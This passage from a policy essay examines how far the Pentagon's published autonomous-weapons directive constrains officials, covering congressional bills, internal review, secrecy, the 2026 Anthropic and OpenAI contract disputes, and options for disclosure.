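The House draft of the NDAA leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon than the Senate text does. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would have the Pentagon update its policy within a year and include procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. They see a risk that detailed rules in a statute will become rigid or outdated, and suggest that such rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to review them. The risk is real, but a directive can be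 too easy to change, since the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote.

Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before. In both chambers, Democrats objected to the war in Iran, not to the rules on autonomous weapons. On 23 July, senators withdrew a motion to take up their bill, according to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2026). In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the 2027 military budget, *Defense, 2027*, still cited S. 4784 as the authorization bill.

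News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no final act, so none of these provisions appears to be law. In June, LegiScan's *US SB4697* (2026) listed the HALO Act as having one sponsor and awaiting action in the Armed Services Committee, which had already approved the Reed and Coons language. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

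## Whether a public rule with undisclosed application works as a check

A rule works as a check on officials when someone who does not answer to them can find out that they broke it and impose consequences, such as a court order, a smaller budget, a canceled contract or public embarrassment. Officials also follow many rules that nobody enforces, so Directive 3000.09 could restrain the Pentagon even if no outsider could catch a violation.

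The table applies this definition to the people who might hold the Pentagon to the directive.

| Who | Answers to the Secretary? | Can learn of a breach? | Can impose a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing officials | Yes | Yes, for weapons that reach them | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Defense committees | No | Partly, from required notices and lists | Yes, through money and legislation |
| Government auditors | No | Yes, when they examine the subject | Only by reporting what they find |
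| Courts | No | Only if someone has grounds to sue | Yes, but breaking a directive rarely gives outsiders such grounds |
| Reporters and campaign groups | No | Rarely, and mostly through leaks | Embarrassment |
| Companies that supply AI | No | Depends on who runs the software | Yes, by ending the contract |

The defense committees come closest to meeting the whole definition. They can restrict funds for autonomous weapons, an option listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Their main weakness is incomplete information, since the yearly lists leave out most weapons the Pentagon has exempted from senior review.

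### The critics' argument

Critics have made the case against the directive in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies the directive.
2. Most of the people who can see this answer to the Secretary of Defense.
3. The Pentagon can waive senior review or rewrite the directive.
4. The published text therefore informs people about the rules without constraining the Pentagon.

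Human Rights Watch accepts the first premise. In 2023 it urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent, in order to "build trust, facilitate monitoring, and promote accountability". It also accepts half of the third premise, since it called the waiver a significant loophole and wanted the Pentagon to limit its use. The other half comes from Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, who said that the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants" (quoted in Howard and Versweyveld, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, 2026).

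The second premise is a reconstruction from the directive's list of reviewers. Human Rights Watch asked who decides whether a weapon needs review, but did not argue that the reviewers lack independence. The conclusion is also stronger than that of Human Rights Watch. The group wrote that several of the directive's requirements could help if the Pentagon applied them properly, but that they would be truly effective only alongside prohibitions and openness about the process.

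The full argument also depends on the unstated assumption that officials will ignore a rule unless an outsider can punish them for breaking it.

### What Congress can see

A defender of the directive could answer the first premise by pointing to Congress. The public lets its representatives keep military secrets on its behalf, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to give it notice of changes and waivers, along with yearly lists of reviewed weapons. If the Pentagon complies, some outsiders see how it applies the directive, so on this view reporters don't need to.

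This reply is good in principle, but the public can't tell whether the committees received the first lists, and the committees can't check the decisions that keep most weapons out of review. Members who learn something from a classified annex can't repeat it in public, so they can pressure the Pentagon through funding and legislation but not by embarrassing it. The premise is therefore true of the public and partly true of Congress.

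### Reviewers inside the Pentagon

Officials who answer to the Secretary can still say no to him. Senior review requires approval from three separate offices, whose heads have different concerns. The under secretary for policy, for example, has to deal with allies, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs with the troops who would fight beside the weapon. A weapon that killed American soldiers could end the career of whoever approved it. Military lawyers have their own professional duties, and the director of operational test and evaluation must by law report to Congress every year.

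This reply assumes that the offices have enough staff and that their employees can refuse without losing their jobs. Events in 2025 and 2026 made both assumptions less plausible.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require. The two-thirds budget cut that the Arms Control Association reported would be in addition to this staff reduction.

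The test director doesn't approve weapons under Directive 3000.09, but advises the approvers through the working group and decides how much testing new operating states need. A smaller staff would have to examine fewer software updates or rely more on the services' own testers. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon has under-tested any weapon, and a small office could concentrate on the most dangerous ones. But the test office reports to Congress more directly than the other reviewers do, so cutting it weakens outside oversight as well as testing.

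The lawyers' position also changed in February 2025, when Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. A Secretary may reasonably want lawyers who help commanders find lawful ways to act. But a lawyer reviewing the search drone would know about the dismissals, and the argument for internal review depends on that lawyer feeling free to reject the drone.

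The offices are also less separate than they look on an organization chart. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is an approver, is responsible for the Barrier Removal Board, and negotiated with Anthropic over the military's use of its AI. Although he could do all these jobs honestly, one of them is to speed things up.

The second premise is therefore more persuasive now than when the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023. Even so, the reviewers may not approve everything. They could have refused several weapons without the public knowing.

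### The price of a visible rewrite

Officials have less freedom to rewrite the directive because it is public and changes could embarrass them. Critics can compare versions, senators can ask questions, and allies can ask American diplomats why a safeguard was removed. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the 2026 update before anyone outside had seen a draft. An official who wanted to delete "appropriate levels of human judgment" would have to expect a public fight.

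The consequences of changing a published rule depend on somebody noticing the change, and the main commentaries on the 2023 text missed the deletion of the rule on lost communications. Publication protects the famous phrases much better than a technical clause.

Publishing the directive also does little to check waivers and exemptions, because they don't change its text. A program office that finds the rules inconvenient has more reason to seek a waiver or exemption than a rewrite, because the public would not see it. Publishing the rules but not how they are applied may therefore push officials toward the least visible ways around them.

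### People who follow the rule anyway

The best objection to the critics' conclusion is that people can act on published criteria long before any review. An engineer at a small drone company, with no security clearance, can read that a weapon must keep to a set time and area and that its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Designing for those requirements at the start is much cheaper than changing the design after a refusal. Program offices can also ask the working group for advice early.

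A public rule also helps officers raise objections. A major who thinks a mission goes beyond what testers examined can cite a numbered paragraph, which the commander can't dismiss as a personal opinion. The major can also cite it in a later complaint to a member of Congress, because the rule itself is not secret.

The directive's text may already have changed behavior without any outsider enforcing it. Michael Horowitz described a mistaken belief that the 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons. If that belief stopped officers from proposing them, the directive restrained the department more than it was meant to. But that restraint should weaken as the Pentagon explains what the directive permits.

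The evidence suggests that the directive constrains officials to the extent that they and their superiors want to follow it, and the public can't measure that extent. The broader conclusion that the text does not constrain the Pentagon is too strong.

### What secrecy protects

The military has good reason to hide how a weapon chooses its targets. Suppose the search drone recognizes a vehicle by the shape of its turret and the heat of its engine. An enemy who knew this could cover the turret and park with the engine off. An enemy who also knew that the drone stops searching after 40 minutes, or that it failed its trials in snow, could hide until the search ended or wait for snow. Publishing such details could get soldiers killed, and few critics of the directive's secrecy would need them.

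Disclosing the number of senior reviews would give an enemy little useful information. Suppose an enemy knows of 12 American drone programs that might produce a weapon able to pick its own targets. Learning that two had passed review would not reveal which two, and a careful enemy would prepare for all 12 anyway.

In 2019, the Pentagon answered a question of this kind when it said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. An answer of "none" lets an enemy put off spending on countermeasures, because it discloses the status of all 12 programs, whereas "two" would leave open which programs it referred to. A defender of secrecy could fairly reply that "none" reveals less in one respect, because a military with no approved weapons has no capability to protect.

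Small counts can still reveal information about individual programs. If only one program was far enough along to need approval, readers could identify it from a count of one. A rise from one to two in a given year would also help them date an approval. The Pentagon could prevent most of these disclosures by delaying publication or giving a range such as "one to five".

The existence of a waiver is more sensitive, at least for a while. If the Pentagon announced a waiver of review as soon as the Deputy Secretary granted it, an enemy could expect a weapon rushed into service within weeks, with unfamiliar weaknesses. Announcing it a year later would usually do much less harm, except perhaps if the waiver were still in force for a weapon the enemy had not yet faced.

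Secrecy may also make it easier for reviewers to refuse approval. A published refusal could damage the manufacturer if outsiders identified its product, and the manufacturer might press for a reversal. Publishing only a yearly total reduces this problem but does not remove it.

All this reasoning about counts is inferred, because officials gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason when they declined to discuss reviews in 2023. The countermeasures argument is a strong reason to withhold target-selection logic and test results, but a weak one for withholding totals published after a delay, and the Pentagon has not publicly offered a better one for those.

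### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic sought a contractual assurance that the directive does not give. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, while negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

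On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The federal appeals court in Washington described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

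The day before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but objected that the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

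The government's main reason was that operational control belonged to the President and the department, "not a tech company", as Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche put it in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Michael gave an example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argued similarly that a supplier embedded deep in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

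Both sides had a point. Voters can't remove a company's executives, and no commander should have to call a supplier during a battle. But a manufacturer often knows best what its product can't do, and the court noted that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The immediate stakes for weapons were also fairly low, since the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service.

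Courts have reached opposite results under two different statutes. The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026, but a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

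Directive 3000.09 had little visible role in this dispute, and Amodei's statement does not mention it. The Pentagon could have argued that a contractual ban was unnecessary because an unreliable model would fail senior review. Anthropic would have had to trust that claim, since suppliers have no right to see review results. A contract for "all lawful uses" also restricts the Pentagon less than the directive does, because the directive is policy and not a statute. Fielding the search drone without review or a waiver would violate the directive but not necessarily any law.

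The directive's role was more explicit in a rival's contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and repeats its requirement that AI in autonomous weapons undergo rigorous testing. Another clause bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy "requires human control". This restriction may exclude very little, because the directive calls for human judgment but does not generally require human control over each attack.

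OpenAI maintains that its contract preserves the current standards even if the Pentagon later changes them. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the sentence citing the directive only describes existing policy, and that references to law in a contract normally follow the law as it changes unless a special clause freezes it. OpenAI's best counterargument is that the contract cites the directive by date, which there was little reason to do if any later version would apply. The court cases that Howard and Versweyveld rely on also mostly concern new legislation, and a department rewriting its own policy is in a different position from Congress. But the published wording does not clearly promise to keep to the 2023 text, and OpenAI should have had that promise written out if it wanted it.

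OpenAI's practical safeguards look more like a check than its citation of the directive does. The company runs the models in the cloud with its own monitoring software, has cleared staff involved, and says it could end the contract after a breach. The court found that Anthropic could neither see the military's prompts nor shut down a deployed model, so it had much less chance of discovering or stopping a breach.

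OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would need models running on the device. That is doubtful under the directive, which defines autonomy by who selects the target, regardless of where the computer is. A model in a data center could choose targets for a drone with a working radio link. Any such protection also covers only one company's software.

### Disclosures between silence and full openness

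The Pentagon could publish a good deal about its decisions without describing any weapon. The US government already does something similar for secret surveillance, reporting each year how many applications went to the court that approves it and how many the court refused. Critics of the court cite its low refusal rate, and defenders reply that officials fix or withdraw weak applications before the court rules on them. The figures have given both sides evidence to discuss, though they have not settled the dispute.

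| Disclosure | What outsiders could test | What they still could not know |
|---|---|---|
| The date the Pentagon delivered its yearly lists to Congress | Whether the committees receive what the law requires | What the lists contain |
| Yearly numbers of reviews, approvals and refusals | Whether officials use the process and ever stop a weapon | Whether the approvals were sound |
| Yearly number of exemptions, by category | How much the Pentagon relies on each exemption | Whether each weapon qualified |
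| Yearly number of waivers, and how many remain in force | Whether an emergency power has become routine | Whether the emergencies were real |
| Auditors' findings from a sample of exemption records | Whether officials give adequate reasons | Which weapons the auditors examined |
| Review status of weapons already shown in public | Whether a known weapon passed, was exempt or had a waiver | How it selects targets |

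The date of delivery would be the cheapest to disclose, and it is hard to see how it could help an enemy.

Counts of the Pentagon's decisions would take more work to interpret. Suppose the Pentagon reported that in one year it had approved six weapons, refused none, waived review for three and exempted 25 as semi-autonomous. A third of the nine weapons that needed review would have skipped it, giving Congress good reason to ask about the waivers. The lack of refusals would be harder to interpret, because program offices might have dropped their worst designs before seeking approval. The 25 exemptions might all be for ordinary homing missiles.

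A narrower, more useful count would cover only weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves but are exempt because the Pentagon doesn't intend them to do so. It would show how often a weapon's classification depends on a statement of intent. The Pentagon would also have to say what it counts as one weapon, or it could count a heavily modified drone under an existing entry.

Someone has to read the records to judge whether an exemption was correct, because a count can't show that. The Government Accountability Office is the obvious candidate, since it works for Congress and can handle classified files. It could examine 30 exemptions and publish only how many lacked a convincing reason.

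Gillibrand's (2026) bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would give Congress more information earlier. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the military first deployed a category of high-consequence AI, including autonomous weapons. The notice would describe the mission, the tests, the safeguards and the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could send it up to 48 hours after deployment.

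The committees would then normally have time to object before anyone used the weapon, which the present waiver notice does not guarantee. But one notice might cover a whole category, so a second model of search drone might not require a new one. A bill about AI might also not cover a weapon that picks its targets with conventional software. The public would learn nothing directly from the notices, although the Pentagon could publish how many it sends each year.

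Published figures would also make leaks more useful. If an officer showed a reporter a signed waiver today, it would not contradict any recent public statement, because the Pentagon no longer comments on particular weapons. If the Pentagon had reported no waivers for that year, the same document would show that the report was false, and Congress could ask the official responsible to explain the discrepancy.
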